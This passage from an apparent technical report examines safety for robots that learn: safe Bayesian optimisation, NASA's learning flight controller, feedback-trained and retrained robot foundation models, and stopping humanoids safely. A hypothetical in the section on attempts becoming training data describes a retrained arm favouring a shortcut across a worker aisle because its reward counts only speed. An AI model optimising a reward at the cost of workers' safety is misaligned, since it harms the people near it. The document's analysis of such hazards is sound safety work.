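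Fiedler, Menn and colleagues object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that nobody can know B in practice. An engineer may know how heavy the arm is and how fast its motors respond, but there is no known way to turn that knowledge into a bound on the norm. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation had used a heuristic instead, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4, and so had lost the guarantee.

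To see whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a norm of 10.

| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theorem, with the norm wrongly assumed to be 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the theorem, with the true norm | 0 |

They chose a δ of 0.01 for the theorem, so no more than about 100 such runs should have occurred. A single artificial function can't show how often real machines would fail, but Stenger and colleagues mention at least one earlier study that reported safety violations because its model had the wrong settings.

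Choosing a very high bound to be safe doesn't work either. In the example with three tests, a bound of 10 would make β at least 10. The lower confidence bound at gain 2.0 would then be slightly below zero, even though that gain has just scored 1.0, and the algorithm could not try anything new.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that doesn't need the norm for safety. It relies on L, the most the score can change per unit of gain, and E, the largest possible measurement error. If a test at gain a scores y, another gain a′ counts as safe when y − E − L|a − a′| is at least the threshold. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which safe gain to try next, so a bad model may lead to wasted tests but not unsafe ones. If L is 2 and E is 0.2 in the example, the first test makes gains from 1.6 to 2.4 safe, and the second extends the range to 2.95. The algorithm would have to try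 2.8 before it could try 3.2.

This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct, and engineers can understand what the two numbers mean. But L may be hard to find. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating it in a simulation or through a sensitivity analysis. Estimating it from tests on the real arm is circular, because those tests would already have to be safe. The score could fall much more steeply once the arm begins to shake, so an engineer who has only seen the arm run smoothly may set L too low.

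Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from data during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) did this, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, gave statistical guarantees for the estimate and a proof that the algorithm is safe. They tested it on simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. Earlier that year, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) had concluded that algorithms like SafeOpt cannot be shown to be safe in practice as long as they depend on a numerical bound for the norm. Estimating the norm answers part of this objection, since nobody has to guess it in advance. Still, measurements near a safe start can hardly reveal a sharp drop farther out, so the proof presumably needs some assumption about how the function behaves there.

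Even a valid guarantee may be weak by the standards of functional safety. If δ is 0.01 and each tuning run lasts an hour, the theorem allows up to one run in a hundred to include an unsafe test. This rate of 10⁻² per hour is ten thousand times the upper limit for PL d. Setting δ to 10⁻⁶ would add at most 2.2 to β if R equals √λ, but nobody can be that sure of the kernel and the norm. It therefore seems best to use safe Bayesian optimisation to protect the machine and rely on independent safety functions to protect people.

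### A neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned during the flight. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, was meant to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a failure. In the first flights, a learning network estimated how the aircraft was responding, but its output did not reach the controls.

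In the second version, the network did affect the controls. A conventional control law turned the pilot's stick movements into commands, based on a model of the undamaged aircraft. The network compared the aircraft's actual rotation with the rotation the stick movements should have produced, and added a correction to the commands. It kept adjusting its parameters to reduce the difference.

Engineers confined the network's correction to a window that could shift only slowly, so the network could not suddenly command a large movement. If the correction stayed at the window's limits for too long, the system returned to the conventional controls. The pilot could also switch the network off, and NASA allowed it to run only at certain speeds and altitudes.

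The limits and the conventional controls did not change in flight, so engineers could verify them with the usual methods. For the network, they had simulated flights and mathematical arguments for stability, and those arguments depended on assumptions about the aircraft. NASA researchers also developed a tool that estimated how uncertain the network's output was while it learned. But no ground test could cover every set of parameters the network might reach in flight.

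In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA described flights in which software froze one of the aircraft's horizontal tail surfaces while the pilot tried to fly in formation. With the network learning, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. Even when engineers limit a network's commands, they can't limit how a person will react to them. A test pilot expects trouble and can switch the network off, whereas a warehouse worker may not know that the robot is learning.

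### Learning from the worker's ratings

Some robots learn from the people around them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or correct a robot's behavior, and an algorithm turns their responses into a reward that the robot learns to increase. This could help a robot learn which movements make people uneasy, which is hard to write as a formula.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such work for robots that share tasks with people. The review screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Half of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. The studies most often measured people's satisfaction and mental workload. Only one measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety.

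Coroiu and colleagues then ran a virtual-reality experiment at their institute, which is part of the German Aerospace Center. Participants sorted the contents of crates by color for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot brought new crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor. Its path crossed those of two other robots, and to prevent collisions, a safety stop halted robots that came within a metre of each other or the participant. Participants rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the humanoid robot had kept enough distance. The 23 people in one group could open the rating window whenever they liked, while the 21 in the other received a prompt after every third crate.

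| | Participants chose when to rate | System prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 78% | 93% |

The prompts produced more ratings without a clear increase in mental workload, but unprompted ratings more closely matched people's answers to a later questionnaire on perceived safety. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Unprompted ratings may also have depended more on how close the robot came to hitting the participants, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. The averages imply roughly 1.2 negative ratings per person in the unprompted group, compared with about 0.6 in the prompted group. Prompts that arrive just after a crate delivery may reach people when they are satisfied with the robot.

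Coroiu and colleagues conclude that the timing of feedback is a key part of ensuring safety. Their experiment supports a narrower claim about the quality of ratings, because the robot ran ordinary navigation software and did not learn from the ratings. They also excluded four people who gave no ratings and who were presumably in the group without prompts. A robot that learned only from volunteered ratings would learn nothing about what such people find alarming, and it might treat their silence as approval.

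Ratings can also drift as people get used to a robot. If workers stop objecting to close passes, a robot that learns from their ratings will come closer. An integrator should therefore let ratings affect only choices that are already safe. The arm can learn to stay two metres away if workers prefer that, but ratings should never bring it closer than the protective separation distance.

### When the worker and the robot both adapt

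People who work beside a machine every day learn its timing. Suppose a palletising arm always pauses for 2.0 seconds after placing a carton, and a worker uses the pause to pick up fallen cartons. Over a week, the controller learns to shorten the pause to 1.2 seconds. The arm still keeps to its speed limit, and its safety functions are unchanged. But in the 0.8 seconds removed from the pause, a worker moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.28 metres, which is more than the separation distance of 1.19 metres. If the detector works, the arm stops in time, though the startled worker may jump back and trip over a pallet. If the detector misses the worker, relying on the old pause puts them in the arm's path.

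A change like this can also undermine the original risk assessment, which required PL d because the worker could usually step out of the way. A worker who no longer knows when the arm will move is less likely to avoid it, so the cell might need PL e even though the arm is no faster or stronger.

As Coroiu and colleagues point out, the robot adapts to the worker's feedback and the worker then responds to the changed robot, so the next round of feedback reflects a different relationship between them. For example, if workers start keeping farther away because the arm has become erratic, the data will contain fewer close encounters, and the controller may treat that as success.

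There is some evidence that predictability matters. In a 2015 experiment, Anca Dragan and colleagues found that people worked more smoothly with a robot arm whose movements made its goal obvious early on, and that movements planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues reported in 2017 that teams did better when the robot and the person adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted, and that people kept their trust in the robot. Neither experiment followed people working for weeks beside a slowly changing machine, so it is unclear whether small, frequent changes that people may not notice are safer than one large change that everyone sees.

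Until somebody tests this, an integrator can keep constant the behavior that workers rely on, such as the length of the pause and the side the arm approaches from, and let the controller tune only what they are unlikely to notice, such as the damping of small vibrations. Larger changes can wait until the start of a shift, when a supervisor can explain them and workers can watch a few cycles from outside the cell. If protective stops become more frequent after a change, workers may still be relying on the robot's old behavior.

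## A robot model retrained on its own working experience

Safe Bayesian optimisation usually adjusts only a few numbers in a controller. Physical Intelligence, an American company, instead retrains controllers with billions of parameters on recordings of their own successes and failures. These controllers are robot foundation models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into motion. Developers train each one on data from many tasks and kinds of robot.

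*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's November 2025 model, which began as a network already trained on images and text and was then trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In the experiments, the model received images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first generated the next step as text, for example "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller attached network then generated joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for each second of motion.

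The model is frozen while the robot works. The company then collects the results, retrains the model and installs the new version, so each round is a batch update. Amin and colleagues say they chose batch updates over online learning for convenience and consider online learning a promising next step.

### How attempts become training data

For each job, the company combines three kinds of data:

- In demonstrations, a person steers the arms remotely through the whole job.
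- In the robot's own attempts, the model works alone and a person labels the result a success or a failure.
- In corrections, an expert watches an attempt and takes over when it goes wrong.

A failed attempt may still contain many good movements, so the developers need to separate the useful parts from the mistakes. They train a second network, called a value function, to predict the total reward still to come. Each time step has a reward of −1, success adds nothing, and failure adds a large negative number. For a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a series of N actions is

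A = (r₁ + … + r_N) + V_after − V_before

where r₁ to r_N are the rewards for those steps and V is the value function's prediction. Suppose it predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If it fumbles and still has 190 steps to go, the advantage is −40.

During training, each action has a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage, a measure of how much better it went than expected, exceeds a threshold. The model therefore learns from both good and bad actions. When the robot is working, the company gives the model the positive label so that it produces actions like those labeled positive in training. Amin and colleagues label all human corrections positive, although they acknowledge that even experts don't correct consistently.

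This reward measures only speed and completion. Suppose the palletising arm can swing a carton over the pallet in 200 steps or across the aisle in 150, and a protective stop adds 500 steps. Even if one trip in twenty across the aisle causes a stop, stops add an average of only 25 steps per trip, half of what the shortcut saves. Retraining would then favor the shortcut. The shortcut would score even better if the supplier collected the data on a night shift when nobody walks through the aisle. An engineer could add a penalty for protective stops or for entering the aisle, but only after recognizing the hazard.

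### What the retrained robots achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a pair of six-jointed arms. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful jobs per hour. The table compares the final models with versions not yet trained on the robots' own experience.

| Job | Time limit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds, and success exceeded 90% |
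| Fold a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half, but success stayed below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures fell by about half, and success exceeded 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | Throughput doubled after two rounds, with about 90% success at both folding and labelling |

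The espresso robot ran for 13 hours, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The boxes were for real packaging in a factory. A failure rate near one in ten would be high for a packing line, though most of the box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The researchers also tried to remove a single mistake. They placed a T-shirt in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. This suggests that a supplier can fix a known fault with fairly little data, but the test used one orange shirt in one starting position, so it shows little about how the fix affected the robot's folding of other shirts.

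The success rate also mixes failures with very different consequences for safety. Spilling the coffee and finishing a few seconds late both count as failures, so an update that made the robot faster but more likely to spill coffee could raise the success rate. Neither metric measures how close the arms come to a person or how hard they hit something.

### Successors in 2026

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced *π0.7*, a successor to π∗0.6. The π∗0.6 results came from specialist models, each tuned for one job. The company says a single π0.7 model matches their success rates on the same jobs and sometimes works faster. It trained the new model partly on data from the specialists.

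Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* how they could train on slow and failed attempts without teaching the model to copy them. They labelled attempts with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. An operator can then ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. A factory could therefore change π0.7's behavior by editing its prompt, without retraining it. An integrator should treat the prompt as part of the task program and check stopping distances again before anyone requests more speed.

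The model can also attempt jobs for which the company collected no demonstrations. When researchers asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence searched the training data for the source of this ability and found two recordings of a robot with an air fryer and some data from another robot, none of which closely resembled the new task. If developers struggle to trace a behavior to its training data, an assessor can't use a list of training tasks to predict everything the robot will attempt.

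In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method for online reinforcement learning that improves robots' performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data. In October it opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on cloud computers. A factory may then retrain the controller itself. The protective stop should still run on hardware in the robot cell, so that a lost connection to the cloud can't disable it.

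Customers have good reason to install these updates. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner whose robots package online orders. The partner reported that throughput and reliability improved clearly with each generation from π0 to π0.6. This is a customer's general impression, published on the supplier's own website, so it can't show whether particular items became harder to pack.

### How the models scored on industrial readiness

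Kube and colleagues assessed 324 robot foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, grouped into eleven areas. The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met only 12% of the criteria. Scores were lowest in safety, which has 18 of the criteria.

| Area | Models that met at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75.3% | 9.9% |
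| Data requirements | 70.7% | 9.7% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Working with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Only 11 models met any of the 18 safety criteria. Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts when a robot's actions will lead to trouble, met the most, with four. One criterion requires the system to check continuously for danger and react at once. Kube and colleagues found text relevant to this criterion in 81% of the papers, but only one model met it. Another criterion requires developers to verify safety again after any retraining and to ensure that retraining can't bypass the separate safety logic.

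The scores depend on a language model that read each paper and marked a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it. Kube and colleagues compared its ratings of three papers with an expert's, and the two agreed on 96.6% of 447 decisions. This is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because the expert marked only 31 criteria as met, so marking every criterion unmet would have produced 93% agreement. The language model missed about a fifth of the criteria that the expert marked as met. The evidence is especially weak for safety, where the expert marked only one criterion as met across all three papers.

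The survey mainly shows that developers rarely document the safety evidence an integrator would need. For example, the expert credited π0, Physical Intelligence's first general model, with meeting four criteria, none of them about safety. A low score doesn't mean that a robot is dangerous, because many of the papers describe laboratory experiments, and a factory would add its own scanner and protective stop.

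### When the average improves and some cases get worse

After a batch update, the supplier can repeat the old tests on the new version, but a higher average doesn't guarantee that everything that used to work still does. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a supplier tests the palletising model on the same 1,000 cases before and after an update:

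| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version failed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The success rate rises from 90% to 94%, but 20 cases that used to work now fail. If those cases have nothing in common, most customers will be glad of the update. But suppose all 20 involve cartons in shiny wrap, and the test set contains only 25 such cartons. The new version then drops or misplaces at least 80% of them, so a warehouse that ships mostly shiny cartons has a much worse robot than before.

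When testing on a physical robot, the supplier also has to allow for chance. If an unchanged model had a 90% chance of success in every case, testing it twice would produce about 90 apparent regressions per 1,000 cases, so the supplier has to repeat suspect cases with both versions. If the old version succeeds 19 times out of 20 and the new one only 8, the difference is probably not due to chance. Person detectors are easier to compare because a tester can run both versions on the same stored images. A task controller's movements change the scene, so stored images can't show what would have happened after a different movement.

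Such tests take a lot of robot time. Each attempt at the box job can take up to ten minutes, so 1,000 attempts could take 167 hours on one robot, or about 42 hours on four. Amin and colleagues collected 960 attempts for that job in each round of training, so checking an update this thoroughly would take about as much work as collecting the data for it.

Their own results show that an update can also make a robot worse on average. The box robot's throughput fell after the first round and improved only after the second. A supplier who measured only the success rate, which rose in both rounds, would have missed the fall.

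### Why training for one task affects others

Regressions often come from forgetting, where a network loses an old skill while training on new data. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described training a small network on sums that included the number 1, then on sums that included 2. The network quickly lost the ability to solve the first set.

Forgetting happens because the skills share parameters. Training moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the error on the new data. If g_new and g_old are the gradients of the errors on the new and old tasks, one training step changes the old task's error by approximately

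−η (g_old · g_new)

Training on a new task also improves the old one when the gradients for the two tasks point in similar directions, and makes it worse when they point in opposing directions. Suppose one parameter sets how firmly the gripper holds every kind of carton. Training on fragile cartons lowers it, and heavy cartons begin to slip. In a real network, such conflicts can involve millions of parameters.

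The usual remedy is to keep old examples in the training data, so that losing an old skill increases the training error. Amin and colleagues keep all the earlier data for the job. They also start each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, which they found useful for keeping unwanted changes from building up over several rounds. But the new version then isn't a small edit of the one in service, so the supplier has little reason to assume that old test results still apply.

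Specialist models also limit the damage retraining can do, because retraining a laundry model can't affect a separate espresso model. If a factory uses a single general model, the supplier may retrain it to fold boxes better and also change how the robots carry hot coffee.

Developers can also freeze most of the network and train only a small part. The frozen parameters are then easy to verify, but if every command passes through the trained part, any of them may still change. Alternatively, developers can limit how far each round of training shifts the model's behavior. Amin and colleagues tried this with PPO, a standard method. A tight limit kept the training stable, but the robot performed far worse than with their own method. A limit on the average change also would not rule out a large change in a rare case.

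### Updating a controller beneath safety functions

If independent safety functions protect people, a regression in the task controller usually results in lost cartons and time. The update can still affect safety by changing how often those functions have to act. Suppose a learned person detector triggers the protective stop and fails once in five million approaches. If two approaches an hour require a stop, there are 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within PL d. If a retrained controller takes the shortcut across the aisle and six approaches an hour require a stop, the same detector has a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is outside PL d.

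A conventional stop circuit is less sensitive to this, because many of its hardware faults don't depend on how often it acts. Still, relay contacts wear with each operation, so more frequent stops can shorten their life.

The update can also change where a dropped load lands. If the gripper loses a carton 1.5 metres above the floor while moving sideways at 1.0 metre per second, the carton lands about 0.55 metres away. If retraining raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second, it lands 0.83 metres away, perhaps outside the area the integrator kept clear. The integrator therefore needs to reassess tools, loads and speeds after an update.

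Workers can also ask a model that follows spoken or written instructions to do a job that nobody has assessed. π0.7 can peel vegetables, so it can already work with sharp tools. One of Kube and colleagues' safety criteria requires the system to reject dangerous commands, such as "grab knife and throw". A more dependable protection would be to keep the knives in a locked drawer and use an ordinary program that passes only approved instructions to the model.

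### Updating the safety function itself

If the retrained model is part of a safety function, the update replaces the model that the assessor certified. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the table are people approaching the arm, and success means the detector finds them in time. The 20 regressions are then people whom the old detector found in time and the new one does not. A lower overall miss rate does not make up for this if all 20 are maintenance workers kneeling behind pallets.

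By the rule of three, each version also needs its own 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support PL d through testing alone. A supplier who retrains the model every month would need more than 4,000 robots running day and night to finish testing one version before the next arrived.

A learned component can also become part of a safety function without anyone planning it. Amin and colleagues show that their value function's prediction drops when an attempt goes wrong. An engineer might reasonably use such a drop to pause the robot before it damages a box. But if people begin to rely on that pause to protect them, the value function becomes part of a safety function. Yet it learned to predict how long a job will take, and the company retrains it along with the controller in every round.

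### Measuring safety on physical robots

Both Physical Intelligence models were tested on physical robots, but throughput and success rates don't measure safety near people. The controllers described earlier that were trained together with a safety filter were tested in simulation, and the physical arm that Parma and colleagues tested had no learned controller. None of these experiments shows how a retrained foundation model behaves under a safety filter when a worker approaches the robot.

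A supplier could easily collect some of this evidence by logging, for each version, the protective stops, the dropped loads and the arm's highest speed whenever somebody is within two metres. In the example above, the retrained controller would cause about 48 protective stops in an eight-hour shift instead of 16. A supervisor would notice that on the first day and could go back to the old version long before anyone had enough data to measure the rate of dangerous failures.

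## Stopping a walking robot whose balance is learned

A protective stop can still halt a bolted-down robot arm if a retrained task controller makes it do something dangerous, and the arm's brakes normally bring it to rest if it loses power. A two-legged robot, however, falls over when it loses power. Michele Silva of the functional safety firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a Wall Street Journal article, which Mint carried in the summer of 2026, that a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

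A humanoid therefore needs its balancing controller in order to stop safely. This controller is often a neural network that learned to walk in simulation. It normally moves the robot around, which makes it part of the task controller. But if a protective stop works by sending the network a command to keep the robot still, the network is also part of a safety function, and TR 5469 would put it at Level A1, like the person detector. A safety filter doesn't remove this problem, because the filter's fallback also has to keep the robot upright.

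### The energy in a fall

Suppose a robot weighs 90 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If the centre of mass drops all the way to the floor, the fall releases

E = mgh = 90 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 795 joules

The real figure is slightly lower because a robot lying down still has its centre of mass perhaps 0.1 metres above the floor, which leaves about 706 joules. The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has 45 joules of kinetic energy, and a 10-kilogram carton that falls 1.5 metres lands with 147 joules.

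We can roughly estimate the speed by treating the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that tips over around its feet. Its moment of inertia is I = mL²/3, or about 97 kg m². If all 795 joules go into rotation, ½Iω² = 795, so ω is about 4.0 radians per second and the head hits the floor at 7.3 metres per second. A fall from a 5-degree lean takes about 1.3 seconds, but the robot takes the first 0.9 seconds to reach 30 degrees. Someone who notices the fall only at that point has 0.4 seconds to get out of the way. Without power, a real robot's knees would probably buckle, so it would land closer to its feet and hit less hard.

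Unlike an arm, which has no kinetic energy left once it stops, a humanoid can still fall after stopping. This undermines speed and separation monitoring, because a 1.8-metre humanoid that loses its balance while standing still can hit someone 1.8 metres away. Crouching helps, because lowering the robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres halves the energy it can release in a fall.

### The fail-passive gap

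Machinery standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe. EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls the immediate removal of power a Category 0 stop. But a humanoid's safe state is to stand still under active control, which lasts only as long as its sensors, computer and motors keep working. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 feasibility study from Siemens by Ding, Cui and colleagues, calls this problem the fail-passive gap.

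To see how far existing methods reach, Ding and colleagues used certified components for the part of the safety function outside the robot. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid of about 35 kilograms, picked up a one-inch cube and carried it along a conveyor in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If somebody interrupted the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a stop message over an industrial wireless link. A program on the robot's own computer received the message and commanded the manufacturer's walking controller to make the robot stand still. If messages stopped arriving, a watchdog timer triggered the same halt.

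By comparison, in a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, two contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power. The contactors have a probability of dangerous failure of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the whole chain has 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which is low enough for PL e. In the humanoid cell, the wireless link and the walking controller replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for the walking controller, and it runs on a computer that isn't safety-rated. The established methods therefore apply only up to roughly the point where the stop message reaches the robot.

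| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to allow 39 milliseconds for the wireless message. If the message instead takes the 192 milliseconds that the watchdog permits, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, the same as the slowest stop when they cut the communication. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances exceed the width of the workspace, even without the robot's own movement towards the person.

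Most of the delay in stopping comes from the robot's legs. The robot can stop quickly with both feet on the floor, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Braking harder may not help, because stopping too abruptly can tip the robot over. A designer therefore has to base the separation distance from people on the point in the robot's stride when stopping takes longest.

The researchers cut the communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill all 12 times. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% of stops, at 95% confidence. The researchers did not claim a performance level for the complete system or recalculate the failure rates in the Siemens example for their own cell. They left stopping distances and the frequency of false stops to a follow-up study.

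They also compare the stop only tentatively to Category 1, in which a machine stops under control and then loses power. Category 2, in which the power stays on, seems closer for a robot that has to keep balancing.

### A learned fallback

Some researchers train a separate fallback controller that takes over in an emergency and brings the robot to a posture with as little risk as possible. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), this posture is an upright stance with both feet on the floor and the arms in a default position. The researchers, three of whom also worked on the August study, added a neural network, called a monitor, that predicts whether the fallback would succeed from the robot's current state. This lets the robot stop while the fallback would still work.

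To train the monitor, they took moments from a job in which a G1 picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They started the fallback from each moment in a simulator and recorded whether the robot reached the posture without falling or hitting anything. When they sampled moments evenly, about 28% of the stops failed. Typically, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, because the fallback controller had no information about its surroundings. Moving the arms to a default position is harmless in open space, but not if a conveyor or a person is in the way.

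On five new runs of the physical robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail and 70.0% of those when it would succeed. The labels for these moments apparently came from simulated stops, so the test is weak evidence of whether the physical robot would have stayed upright. In a simulation with higher friction, the monitor identified only 74.7% of the failures, because the feet gripped the floor and the robot tripped in ways the monitor had not learned.

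At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.4% of failures in simulation, but it also rejected 38% of the moments when a stop would have worked. Sun and colleagues argue that a reliability above 99% satisfies SIL 2. This would be roughly right for a safety function that has to act at most once a year, because IEC 61508 then limits the probability of failure per use. For a function that has to act more often, the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the robot got into an unstoppable state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of these states would fail 6 × 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 6,000 times the limit. According to the August study, which is more careful, such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

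### Choosing between a stop and a fall

Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a stop controller and two networks that estimate whether it will succeed (*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, September 2026). If both networks predict success in five consecutive readings, the robot tries to stop. Otherwise its motors switch to damping, which resists the joints' movement while the robot falls.

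The researchers started a simulated G1 from 179,650 moments in recordings of human movement, and the stop controller succeeded in 96.4% of them. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, and became much less reliable between 2 and 3, so a supplier would have to test the stop again if a retrained robot foundation model made the robot walk faster. The researchers tested the networks' decisions separately, on movements similar to the training data:

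| | Stop would succeed | Stop would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Networks approve the stop | 13,873 | 31 |
| Networks choose the fall | 1,491 | 766 |

Long and colleagues emphasise that the networks wrongly approved only 31 of 797 failures, but the networks would also have caused 1,491 unnecessary falls. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times, while one that followed the networks would have fallen 2,288 times, nearly three times as often. A damped fall may be gentler than a failed stop, but the paper reports no impact forces for either and does not track where the robot lands. The decision rule could therefore increase the danger to a worker standing next to the robot.

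The researchers also tried five movements on a physical G1, 30 times each. The three easiest led to between one and three failures each, and the hardest led to 28. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the networks' own output, so these counts are not an independent check on the networks. If the counts are right, even the best result is far from PL d, because a robot that stops twice an hour and fails once in 30 stops falls about every 15 hours.

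Other work deals with falls that cannot be prevented. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise such a fall and another to control it. On a G1, this reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall. The second network was trained to protect the robot, with a penalty for impacts to its head and hands 2,000 times as large as the penalty for impacts to its torso. The contact penalty does not depend on whether a person is underneath. The network also learned to spread the impact over time by rolling, which could carry the robot into someone whom a straight fall would have missed.

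### What companies do now

The most dependable protection is still to keep people away. Agility, an American company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, according to Mint. The cage serves the same purpose as a traditional robot fence, but its panels must also withstand a falling robot.

Other companies use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, and its co-founder says that the robot "will not fall". Keeping that weight low helps, and a wheeled base can usually stop without power, but an integrator should still check whether the robot can tip when it brakes while holding a heavy load high. Cobot's founder says that its robots move at walking speed and have a limited grip.

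The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder says that if a joint fails and the robot can't recover its balance, it will collapse onto itself. If this works, the fall would endanger people in a much smaller area than if the robot toppled at full length. But a controlled collapse needs some working joints and a working controller, so it may not protect anyone when the robot loses all power.

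Suppliers also offer sensors and safety computers. Nvidia says its new system for humanoids can interpret sensor data about hazards and stop the robot when conditions aren't safe. Fort Robotics sells controllers and software that combine information about a person's position and pose from several sources, including sensors in the workspace. These are the companies' own descriptions, without published failure rates. Even if the products work as described, they mainly help determine when the robot should stop, and the robot still has to stay upright while stopping.

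### A standard for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots at industrial sites. According to BSI, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap.

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will include robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It won't cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, or robots in homes. Part 1 deals with the robot as a product, and a later Part 2 will deal with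 installing it for a particular job.

The planned ISO standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft. Work on adopting it as a European standard began in March 2026, according to the German entry, DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, Mint reports. Until then, factories that buy humanoids have no dedicated standard to check them against.

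### Incidents in 2026

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. This is mildly reassuring, but the companies have an interest in saying so, and few humanoids have worked close to people for long.

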